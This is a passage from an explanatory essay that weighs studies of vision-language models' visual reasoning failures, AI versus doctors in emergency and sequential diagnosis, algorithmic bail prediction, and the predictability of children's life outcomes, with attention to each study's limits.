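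Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether the failures arise because the encoder passes on too coarse a description. For two small open models, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output alone. It could tell whether two circles overlapped and how often two lines crossed with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy, so the encoder had kept the detail and the language model had failed to use it, as in Gong's n-back tests.

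The comparison favors the classifier, which learned to answer one question about one kind of picture, while the language model has to handle any question. But another result supports the same conclusion. Of two models with the same encoder, the one with a much larger language model was far better at naming the circled letter.

Chen and colleagues think the loss happens at a later stage. In their view, models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the "verbalization bottleneck". The language model receives numbers from the encoder, not only words, but it writes out its reasoning in words. On the puzzle with the bins, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the route of each line ("curves down", "runs along the bottom") and mixed up two of the lines where they crossed.

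If words are the problem, writing more of them should not help much, and mostly it hasn't. On the 2024 puzzles, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasoned at length scored 71.6 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the ordinary version. On BabyVision, reasoning raised a large Qwen model's score only from 19.5 to 22.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but it did not improve on puzzles that involve following a line or path. They think this is because a winding line is especially hard to put into words.

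A child would solve a maze by drawing on it, so the researchers also asked image generators to mark their answers on the pictures. The best one, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3 per cent right in the main results (27 per cent in a separate check by human graders) and solved none of the mazes. Being able to draw therefore isn't enough to solve these puzzles, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped the models that had answered in words, since those were different models.

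### Which feature belongs to which object

The other proposed cause is the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which feature belongs to which object. Suppose a brain or a network has one signal for "red", one for "blue", one for "square" and one for "circle". A red square next to a blue circle switches on all four signals, and so does a blue square next to a red circle. Unless it also records which colour goes with which shape, it can't tell the two scenes apart.

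A separate signal for every combination would avoid the confusion, but eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 signals instead of 16 shared ones, and the difference grows rapidly with each further kind of feature. Shared signals also make learning easier, because what the system learns about red squares can carry over to other red things.

People get around the problem by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they make binding errors, such as reporting a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) suggested that models fail on crowded pictures for the same reason, and tested this with tasks that psychologists use on people.

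In the easy version of a search task, the model had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one. GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were always right, whether there were four other circles or 50. In the hard version, the model had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so it had to consider both colour and shape. The models were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, and much less often as the number grew.

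People show the same pattern. They spot the odd green circle immediately, however many red ones surround it, but they take longer to find the green L with each added letter. If they have to answer at once, their accuracy falls as well.

People can count at a glance only up to about four to six objects, and the models had a similar limit. They were accurate with up to about five objects and much less accurate with more, although their context windows could have held descriptions of thousands. They did better when the objects differed in colour and shape, as the theory predicts, because objects that share fewer features are harder to confuse. The Olympic logo can't explain this result, since the pictures showed many kinds of shape.

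In a third task, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to list everything in a picture. A model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might mistakenly report a yellow X. The models made the most errors on pictures with the most trios that could be confused in this way.

The comparison between the models and people given only a brief glance has limits. Campbell and colleagues compared the models with earlier studies of people, most of which measured speed rather than accuracy. In the search and counting tasks, they also told the models to describe each object before answering, which someone who sees a display for a fraction of a second has no time to do. Describing the objects apparently helped the models little, perhaps because the encoder had processed the whole picture only once.

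In a final experiment, the models compared pairs of shapes, which appeared either in one picture or in separate pictures. GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85 per cent of cases with one picture and in 100 per cent with separate pictures. Gemini 1.5 listed every feature correctly either way, but chose the matching pair only 56 to 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. It had trouble comparing the pairs, so binding problems don't account for every failure.

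Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked inside vision-language models and found that they bind features by tracking the positions of objects. The researchers traced the models' binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) states that models still bind features much less well than the brain, especially when objects are crowded or look alike, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 to 2025.

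### Tools and rising scores

In all these tests the answer was visible in the picture, but the models couldn't reliably use that information. This counts against the idea that more input channels are enough for better understanding. The weakness is shrinking quickly, however. In August 2026 Qwen, which makes open models, published these BabyVision scores with its new Qwen3.8 27B. The table adds scores for Gemini and the adults from the original paper.

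| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.9% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Adults | 94.1% | |

"With code" means the model could write and run programs while it worked on the puzzle. A program can crop the picture, enlarge a corner, or follow a line from one pixel to the next without losing it at a crossing. In an example on Kimi's page for its K2.5 model, the model uses code to mark the shortest path through a puzzle. With code, Qwen3.8 made fewer than half as many errors on BabyVision and came within nine points of the adults. On a different visual test, ZeroBench, the newer Kimi K3 solved 23 per cent of the problems within five attempts without tools and 41 per cent with them, according to Tabbit.

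The gains from code can't show which of the two proposed causes is right, because either would lead to such gains. Cropping a picture separates the objects, as Campbell and colleagues did by hand, and a program can measure a curve without describing it in words.

The rise without code is more informative. Qwen3.8 27B more than doubled the score of a model of the same size from the previous series. Qwen built it on the design of the earlier Qwen3.5, so better training probably explains most of the improvement, although Chen and colleagues thought that progress might require new designs that keep visual detail throughout the reasoning. Campbell and colleagues had warned that training on crowded scenes might reduce binding errors only by replacing shared signals with separate ones, which would make models generalise less well. Qwen's other visual scores did not fall, which is mild evidence against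 that worry, although BabyVision tests much more than binding.

These are the company's own figures, and they leave out the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The low score for Claude Opus 4.6 is at least believable, because Chen and colleagues had measured 14.2 per cent for its predecessor.

It is harder to tell whether Qwen3.8 has become better at seeing in general or only at puzzles like these. BabyVision's questions and answers are public, and its pictures came from the internet, so similar ones could easily end up in training data. From Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, the BabyVision score rose by 37 points, but the score on RealWorldQA, a test with everyday scenes, rose only from 84.1 to 85.9 per cent. RealWorldQA left less room for improvement, but a general gain as large as the BabyVision scores suggest should probably have raised its score more. Researchers could find out by having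 a program draw new puzzles of unfamiliar kinds after a model has finished training, and by giving the same puzzles to people.

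## Emergency diagnosis with little and with much information

An emergency patient's record starts with a complaint and a few measurements, then grows over the next hours as staff examine the patient and test results come back. If AI judges better because it can hold more information at once, its lead over doctors should grow with the record. One study makes it possible to check this, because it compared a model with doctors at three stages of the same cases.

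### The same patients at three points

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, on patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period, all of whom the hospital later admitted to a ward or intensive care. The published results cover 76 of them.

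The first version of each record came from triage, where a nurse decides how soon a patient needs to see a doctor. It held the patient's age and sex, the main complaint, a presumptive diagnosis, the nurse's note, an urgency rating, how the patient arrived, and the first vital signs. The second version added the emergency doctors' notes, laboratory results and written reports of any scans. The third added the notes of the team that admitted the patient, including their assessment and plan.

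At each point, two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) and two models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. All four gave second opinions from the file, without meeting the patients.

Two other attending physicians, both co-authors of the paper, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and determined the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had reduced every answer to a plain list of disease names to hide its source. The physicians used the Bond scale, which runs from 0, for a list with nothing close to the true diagnosis, to 5, for a list that contains it exactly. A 4 or 5 counted as a success, even if the right diagnosis came last on the list of five.

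Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and for most lists it was. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6 per cent of the lists and correctly named the source of 15.2 per cent. If both figures are shares of all the lists, more than nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. The grading was also fairly subjective, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists before discussing their disagreements.

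### A lead that did not grow

| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Lead of o1 over the doctors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 14.5 points |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 15.1 points |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points |

Both o1 and the doctors diagnosed more patients correctly with more information, but the doctors improved more. Between triage and admission, o1 got 11 more patients right, while the two doctors got 18 and 15 more. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap between o1 and the doctors as widest at triage, but measured against the doctors' average, it was about as wide at the second point. It narrowed only at admission, where the differences were no longer statistically significant.

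The memory argument predicts the opposite. But the narrowing is weak evidence by itself, because it has at least four other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the lead shrank by chance. With 76 patients, a lead of 14.5 points is 11 patients and a lead of 7.2 points is between five and six. If about six cases had been graded differently at admission, the lead would have stayed the same. The individual scores are just as uncertain. o1 scored 67.1 per cent at triage, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 77.

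Another possible explanation is a ceiling effect. As scores rise, there are fewer mistakes left to avoid, so a lead measured in percentage points tends to shrink. Comparing the number of missed diagnoses avoids some of this problem. o1 missed 31 per cent fewer diagnoses than the average doctor at triage, 35 per cent fewer at the next stage and 28 per cent fewer at admission, so on that measure its lead hardly changed. The average doctor still missed the diagnosis for 19 or 20 patients at admission, which left o1 room to increase its lead. A ceiling therefore can't explain why the lead didn't grow, unless most of the remaining cases were impossible to diagnose from the file.

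The later records also contained other doctors' conclusions. By admission, two teams had examined the patient and recorded their assessments. Copying those assessments would often have given the right diagnosis, which would narrow the differences between all the scores.

Both doctors in the comparison specialised in internal medicine. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that internists rarely work at triage but regularly assess patients at admission. The model's lead was smallest at admission, the only stage that is part of their normal work.

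So it isn't clear that the lead shrank. The lead was already there at triage, which matters more for Bostrom's argument. The record at that point was short and the doctors had it in front of them, so forgetting can hardly explain the lead.

### Knowledge and the weighing of evidence

Working memory might still have mattered in another way. A doctor has to keep candidate diseases and facts about the patient in mind, and compare each disease with each symptom. A model that writes out its reasoning, as o1 does, can go through dozens of candidates. The o1 model did better than GPT-4o, which read the same records but normally answers without such reasoning. This is consistent with a larger workspace helping, but o1 was also trained differently, and the doctors could have made notes too.

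Broader knowledge is a simpler explanation. The same paper tested o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The correct diagnosis was on the model's list in 78.3 per cent of cases and was its first choice in 52 per cent. Many of these cases involve a disease that most doctors have never seen, and a doctor who doesn't think of the disease can't diagnose it, however well they remember the file. Published cases may be in a model's training data, but o1-preview did not do significantly worse on those published after its training data ended, and the emergency records had never been public.

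The model also weighed some evidence better than clinicians did. In an earlier study, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated how likely a patient was to be ill before and after a test. In one case, the correct probability of breast cancer after a positive test was between 3 and 9 per cent. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the clinicians' median estimate was 50 per cent and o1-preview's was 2.8. The questions are short enough to read in a minute, so more memory would not prevent such errors, which come from misjudging what a test result means. The model made the same kind of error in a case of suspected urinary infection. The correct probability after a positive test was at most 8.3 per cent, but the clinicians' estimate was 80 and o1-preview's was 90.

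One patient's case does look like an example of what Bostrom had in mind. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes someone with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was failing. The model correctly connected the decline with the patient's recorded history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart, which the team had not done. We can't tell from one patient how often that happens, or whether the team overlooked the lupus or read about it and didn't see that it mattered.

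Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told the same reporters that the model would probably have done worse with the file of someone who had spent a month in hospital, although a larger memory ought to help most with a very long record. This was his opinion, not a result, and newer models handle long inputs much better than those of o1's time.

### What the comparison left out

Newspapers reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors, although the study had not tested any. NPR issued a correction after Panthagani complained. She also objects to the task, because at triage an emergency doctor looks for conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. A doctor asked for five explanations of chest pain may list rare, deadly ones and leave out heartburn. If the patient has heartburn, the list fails on the Bond scale, though the doctor did the job well. Panthagani would rather know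 how often the model misses a deadly condition.

Brodeur and colleagues have a little evidence on this, from 18 teaching cases. At the triage stage, o1-preview listed a median of 92 per cent of the diagnoses that experts had marked as too dangerous to miss. That was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. The researchers name this among the study's limitations and accept that emergency decisions are often about urgency and immediate treatment more than diagnosis. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman claims the experiment shows that the models' skill at diagnosis isn't confined to tidy teaching cases.

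Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a different problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The patients came from one leading hospital, and the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. The model's mistakes might be concentrated among elderly patients or those who speak little English, and an average would hide that.

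The experiment also gave the two doctors only text, so they could not notice, as a doctor at the bedside can, that a patient is grey, sweating or reluctant to answer. The design therefore removed the doctors' advantage over the AI in perception, as the researchers acknowledge. Arjun Manrai, another senior author, says in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that his team is running parallel studies with images and other signals, and that results are improving rapidly. Rodman is more doubtful. He told Narang that the models "are not good at integrating information from many different sources", such as an examination, a conversation and a phone call to a relative or another doctor. He thinks they do well with information that a doctor has already collected.

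Another limitation is the model's age. By the time the paper appeared in April 2026, o1 was well over a year old and OpenAI had replaced it. The researchers expect newer models to do as well or better, which is likely for diagnosis from text. But we couldn't tell from a higher score whether the improvement came from more memory, more knowledge or better reasoning.

### Choosing what to find out

In the Boston study, hospital staff had already chosen which questions to ask and which tests to run. Making those choices is a large part of diagnosis, and a model could be poor at it. Peter Brodeur warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

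A good test distinguishes between the likely explanations. Suppose that 100 confused patients come to a hospital, 60 with a brain infection and 40 with poisoning. A doctor who calls all of them infected is right 60 times. An expensive scan is abnormal in 90 per cent of the infections (54 patients) but also in 80 per cent of the poisonings (32). The doctor should now diagnose infection when the scan is abnormal and poisoning when it is normal, and will be right 62 times (54 + 8). Alternatively, the doctor could ask whether the patient has swallowed anything unusual, which produces far less data than the scan. If 36 of the poisoned patients and only three of the infected ones say yes, the doctor will be right 93 times (36 + 57).

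Microsoft researchers measured this skill in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) by turning 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that start with two or three sentences about the patient. The player can ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and none as giving away the diagnosis. Each round of questions costs $300, the price set for a doctor's visit, and each test costs what an American health system charges for it.

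Twenty-one American and British doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, worked on the 56 most recent cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles, which are to keep a ranked list of likely diagnoses, pick the tests that best separate them, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost, and check the other roles' work. In the table, MAI-DxO runs on OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1.

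| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues found that models that spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, and concluded that gathering information remains crucial. The doctors showed a similar but looser pattern. But stronger models both order more tests and have more medical knowledge, so the pattern doesn't show what the tests alone contributed. Comparisons at similar spending are more informative. GPT-4o spent slightly less than the doctors and was right more than twice as often. When o3 worked through MAI-DxO's five roles without a spending limit, it spent 40 per cent less than it did by itself and was at least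 as accurate.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility early on that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital, and its question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking it. A blood test confirmed this, and the bill was $795. o3 alone collected more data but did worse because the data concerned the wrong explanation.

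All the patients in these cases were ill, most with an uncommon condition, so the study could not measure false alarms, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor or AI that always suspects a rare disease would do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic.

### Doctors with their usual aids

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that Microsoft's system was more than four times as accurate as experienced doctors. But the researchers had not allowed those doctors to use search engines, online references or language models. They explained that the cases were available online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and that they wanted to measure what the doctors themselves knew. Both reasons are sensible, but doctors at work do look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and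 Paramsothy, 2025), a post on a *BMJ* blog, also objected to bold claims based on a study that had not been peer reviewed.

Microsoft published a peer-reviewed version in *Science* in October 2026, this time letting some doctors use reference materials. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, doctors got 22 per cent of the journal cases right without textbooks and internet searches and 36 per cent with them, while MAI-DxO got 83 per cent. Reference materials thus reduced the system's advantage from a factor of four to about 2.3. Textbooks and web searches add knowledge of diseases, not facts about the patient, so gaps in the doctors' knowledge must have caused part of the original difference. 박 also reports an objection from TechCrunch that generalists were attempting cases which specialists or teams would normally handle. Nori and colleagues had raised the same issue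 in 2025. They thought that the models combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth, and that a hospital team might be a fairer comparison.

The new study also included 325 emergency cases from a public database. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3 per cent of these correctly and the doctors 46.8 per cent, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). MAI-DxO's lead was 33.5 points, compared with 47.1 on the journal cases. The lead would be expected to shrink if much of it came from knowing rare diseases, which matter less among emergency patients. However, the reference diagnoses are not entirely reliable. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected 13 of the diagnoses. If those 71 were typical, nearly one in five of the unchecked diagnoses would also be wrong.

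The AI's 33.5-point lead in the Microsoft study is more than twice as large as any in the Boston study, where the doctors read information that others had collected. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore come from deciding what to ask. The comparison is rough, because participants in the Microsoft study had to commit to one diagnosis, while those in Boston could list five. The studies also used different patients and models.

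To separate the effect of memory from these other advantages, researchers would have to give the same model and the same doctors each patient's file at several lengths, from one page to years of notes, with other doctors' conclusions removed. Neither group has reported such a trial. In Microsoft's next study, at the same Boston hospital, patients will talk to the system directly, and its assessments will be compared with those of independent doctors. This will test how well the system questions real patients, who may be frightened, forgetful or unwilling to disclose relevant facts.

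## Predicting bail outcomes and children's lives

In the emergency studies, it was hard to separate how much information a doctor or a model had from how well they used it. Two experiments outside medicine separate them better. In one, New York judges had more information about each defendant than an algorithm had, but the algorithm predicted more accurately who would miss a court date. In the other, researchers had thousands of facts about each child but predicted the child's future only slightly better than a model that used four facts.

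### Judges who knew more than the algorithm

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to make the same prediction, using part of a set of records on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

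The algorithm received about fifty variables covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any missed court dates. The judges had all of this and the full list of charges. They could also see how the defendant behaved and dressed, and they had a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address.

The algorithm was a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants with a few yes-or-no questions, and each new tree concentrates on the earlier trees' errors. Its AUC was 0.707, far from perfect, but it identified some very risky defendants whom judges had released. It gave the 1 per cent it ranked riskiest a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court. Judges released nearly half of that group, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court.

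This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because they may have known the risk and thought that jail was worse. To show that the judges had misjudged the risk, Kleinberg and colleagues had to compare the defendants the judges jailed with those the algorithm would have jailed. But they only had outcomes for defendants the judges had released.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody knows

If a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. This is the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data learns how people behave if a human has judged them safe enough, rather than how everyone would behave.

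In an invented example, 20 of 100 young defendants tell the judge that they plan to leave the city, and the judge jails those 20. Of the 80 released, eight miss court. An algorithm that uses only age would estimate from these 80 that 10 per cent of young defendants miss court, and so predict that two of the jailed 20 would do so if released. The true number might be 15. The algorithm would then greatly underestimate how many more defendants would miss court if the judge released all 100.

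Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known, and used the algorithm to select which of them to jail until the release rate fell to that of the stricter judges. They didn't have to guess any outcomes, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

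The stricter judges jailed an extra 66 people in every 1,000, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, the reduction would have been 20.1 per cent. It could also have matched the judges' reduction by jailing an extra 28 people in every 1,000. All the extra people jailed could have come from the 12 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third did.

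The most lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting hidden risks, in which case the algorithm was benefiting from their skill. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on defendants whom those judges had released, then applied it to people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the stricter judges' defendants should have missed court more often than the model predicted, but they didn't.

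The more ambitious proposal was to have the algorithm rank everyone, which would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved, and assumed they would have acted like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the share of defendants in jail could fall from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent with no more missed dates.

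*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also tested the worst case, in which the most lenient judges never made a mistake and everyone they jailed would have missed court. Missed court dates still fell by about 14 per cent, which was 58 per cent of the original estimate, and the fall in the number of people jailed was 44 per cent of the original estimate. Most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

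These are projections, not the results of a trial. They assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that people frequently override such recommendations. Judges may also care about more than whether defendants miss court. However, ranking defendants by that risk would have reduced arrests for new crimes too, including violent ones, and the researchers could prevent any increase in racial disparities with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with stricter judges is strong evidence that the judges misjudged risk, but the size of the benefit from a new policy is much less certain.

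### Why extra information did not help the judges

The researchers then trained a second algorithm on the same records to predict which defendants a judge was likely to release, without using any data on who later missed court. When a judge's decision differed from the prediction, something outside the records must have caused the difference. This could have been a useful sign, such as a defendant's evasive answer, or the judge's mood.

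The real judges did worse than this imitation of them, which suggests that the signs were not useful on balance. With the same number of extra jailings as before, the imitation would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the judges and 20.1 per cent for the algorithm trained on outcomes. The imitation might have gained from averaging the opinions of many judges, so the researchers also built one for each judge from that judge's own cases. These imitations also did better than the real judges.

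The algorithm that imitates the judge does better than the judge because it is consistent. Suppose a judge weighs criminal records sensibly but is harsher before lunch and softer on people in suits. Over thousands of cases, most of the effects of lunch and suits cancel out, so an algorithm that learns the judge's usual practice keeps the sensible weighing of criminal records. Psychologists had known since the early 1970s that a model of a person's judgements can outperform the person.

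Judges elsewhere seem to follow rules similarly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that small formulas capture most bail decisions for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, but that judges sometimes differ enough that they treat similar defendants unequally.

The New York result shows that the judges' departures from their usual practice did more harm than good overall. Some departures may still have been wise, and some judges may have been good at them, so the result doesn't show that everything a judge sees in court is worthless. A direct test would have the same judges decide some cases from the file alone and others after seeing the defendant.

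Much older research points the same way. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which experts and a formula had predicted the same thing. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though one would expect a person to notice things in an interview that a formula leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that researchers in this tradition largely ignored selective labels, so some of the older comparisons may have been unfair to the experts.

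Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced handicappers, who assess racehorses' chances, to predict the results of past races using five facts about each horse, then 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose. The group was small, and the handicappers had picked the five facts they thought most useful, so the later ones were bound to add less. But then their confidence should have stayed about the same too. Overconfidence makes a forecast worse. Someone who is right 20 per cent of the time has an average Brier score of 0.16 if they say 20 per cent, and 0.17 if they say 30.

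The New York algorithm did have one advantage in memory. Its training data included more than 300,000 defendants with known outcomes, far more than any judge could recall. But Bostrom expected machines to gain by considering more facts about the problem in front of them, and the algorithm considered fewer facts about each defendant than the judge did.

### Six outcomes and 12,942 variables

The second experiment gave the predictors plenty of facts from the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents at each child's birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. They also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and later questioned teachers and the children themselves.

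Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a competition to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15. Each team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families up to the child's ninth birthday, plus the six outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

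They scored the entries with a measure called R², calculated on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of always guessing the average)

On the R² scale, perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average for the training families scores 0, and anything worse is negative. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average grade for every child (the square root of 0.81 is 0.9).

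The organisers had also prepared a simple regression model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all predicted many of the same families well and a few of the same families badly, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades. If one team had chosen a poor method, another should have predicted those children better, so the errors more likely came from the task or the data than from the methods.

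### How more variables can make a prediction worse

Extra variables can make a model's predictions worse, because the model has to learn from its training data which ones to ignore. If none of the 12,942 variables were related to grades, about 650 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance, which lets through one unrelated variable in 20. A model that used them would be learning chance patterns in the sample. These patterns fade as the same source supplies more cases, unlike the shortcuts in X-ray collections.

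Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias, variance and noise can be defined by imagining the same kind of model trained many times, each time on a different sample of families. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the right one, which is the average outcome for families with the same values of the variables. A model that leaves out something important has high bias. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in outcomes among families who look identical in the data, and no model can remove it.

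Suppose 50 variables affect grades, but four of them account for most of the effect, and leaving out the other 46 adds a squared bias of 0.05. Suppose also that the noise has a variance of 1. In an ordinary regression, the variance of the predictions is roughly the noise variance multiplied by the number of variables and divided by the number of training cases. With 50 variables and 500 cases, that is 50/500, or 0.10.

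| | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, 4 variables | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 500 cases, 50 variables | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 50,000 cases, 4 variables | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 50,000 cases, 50 variables | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All 50 variables matter in this example, but with 500 cases it is still better to leave most of them out because the sample is too small to estimate each one's weight reliably. The larger model starts to perform better at around 900 cases.

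In 2009 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this to defend simple rules in general. Unlike Kareev, who looked at the effect of seeing fewer cases, they argued for using fewer facts. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether one of them is the capital, and goes on to the next clue only if that one doesn't separate them. The rule has high bias because it ignores information, but its variance is low. Gigerenzer and Brighton reported that it often predicted new cases better than regression and other more complex methods, particularly when there were few cases to learn from.

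*Psychological AI* applies this thinking to bail, describing a method that selects a few variables, fits a regression, and rounds the weights to simple numbers. It contrasts this method with COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables and predicts no more accurately than untrained online workers. The comparison is weak evidence about how the number of variables affects accuracy, because the company keeps its formula secret and the tool may predict poorly for other reasons.

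The usual reply to Gigerenzer and Brighton is that unrestrained regression is a weak benchmark. Modern methods are regularised: training penalises a model for large weights or for complexity, so a variable counts for little unless there is good evidence in the data for using it. The developer sets the strength of the penalty by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best behaves like a model with an infinitely strong penalty, and ordinary regression like one with none. In all their simulations an intermediate penalty did best, which means that giving weak clues a little weight was better than ignoring them.

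The bail study supports the reply for large samples. Its decision trees, whose complexity the researchers set in this way, produced a 25 per cent larger gain over the judges than a standard regression did. The two methods often disagreed about which defendants were in the riskiest 1 per cent. Among released defendants, 54.4 per cent of those placed in that group only by the trees missed court, compared with 40 per cent of those placed there only by the regression. But the simpler regression also beat the judges.

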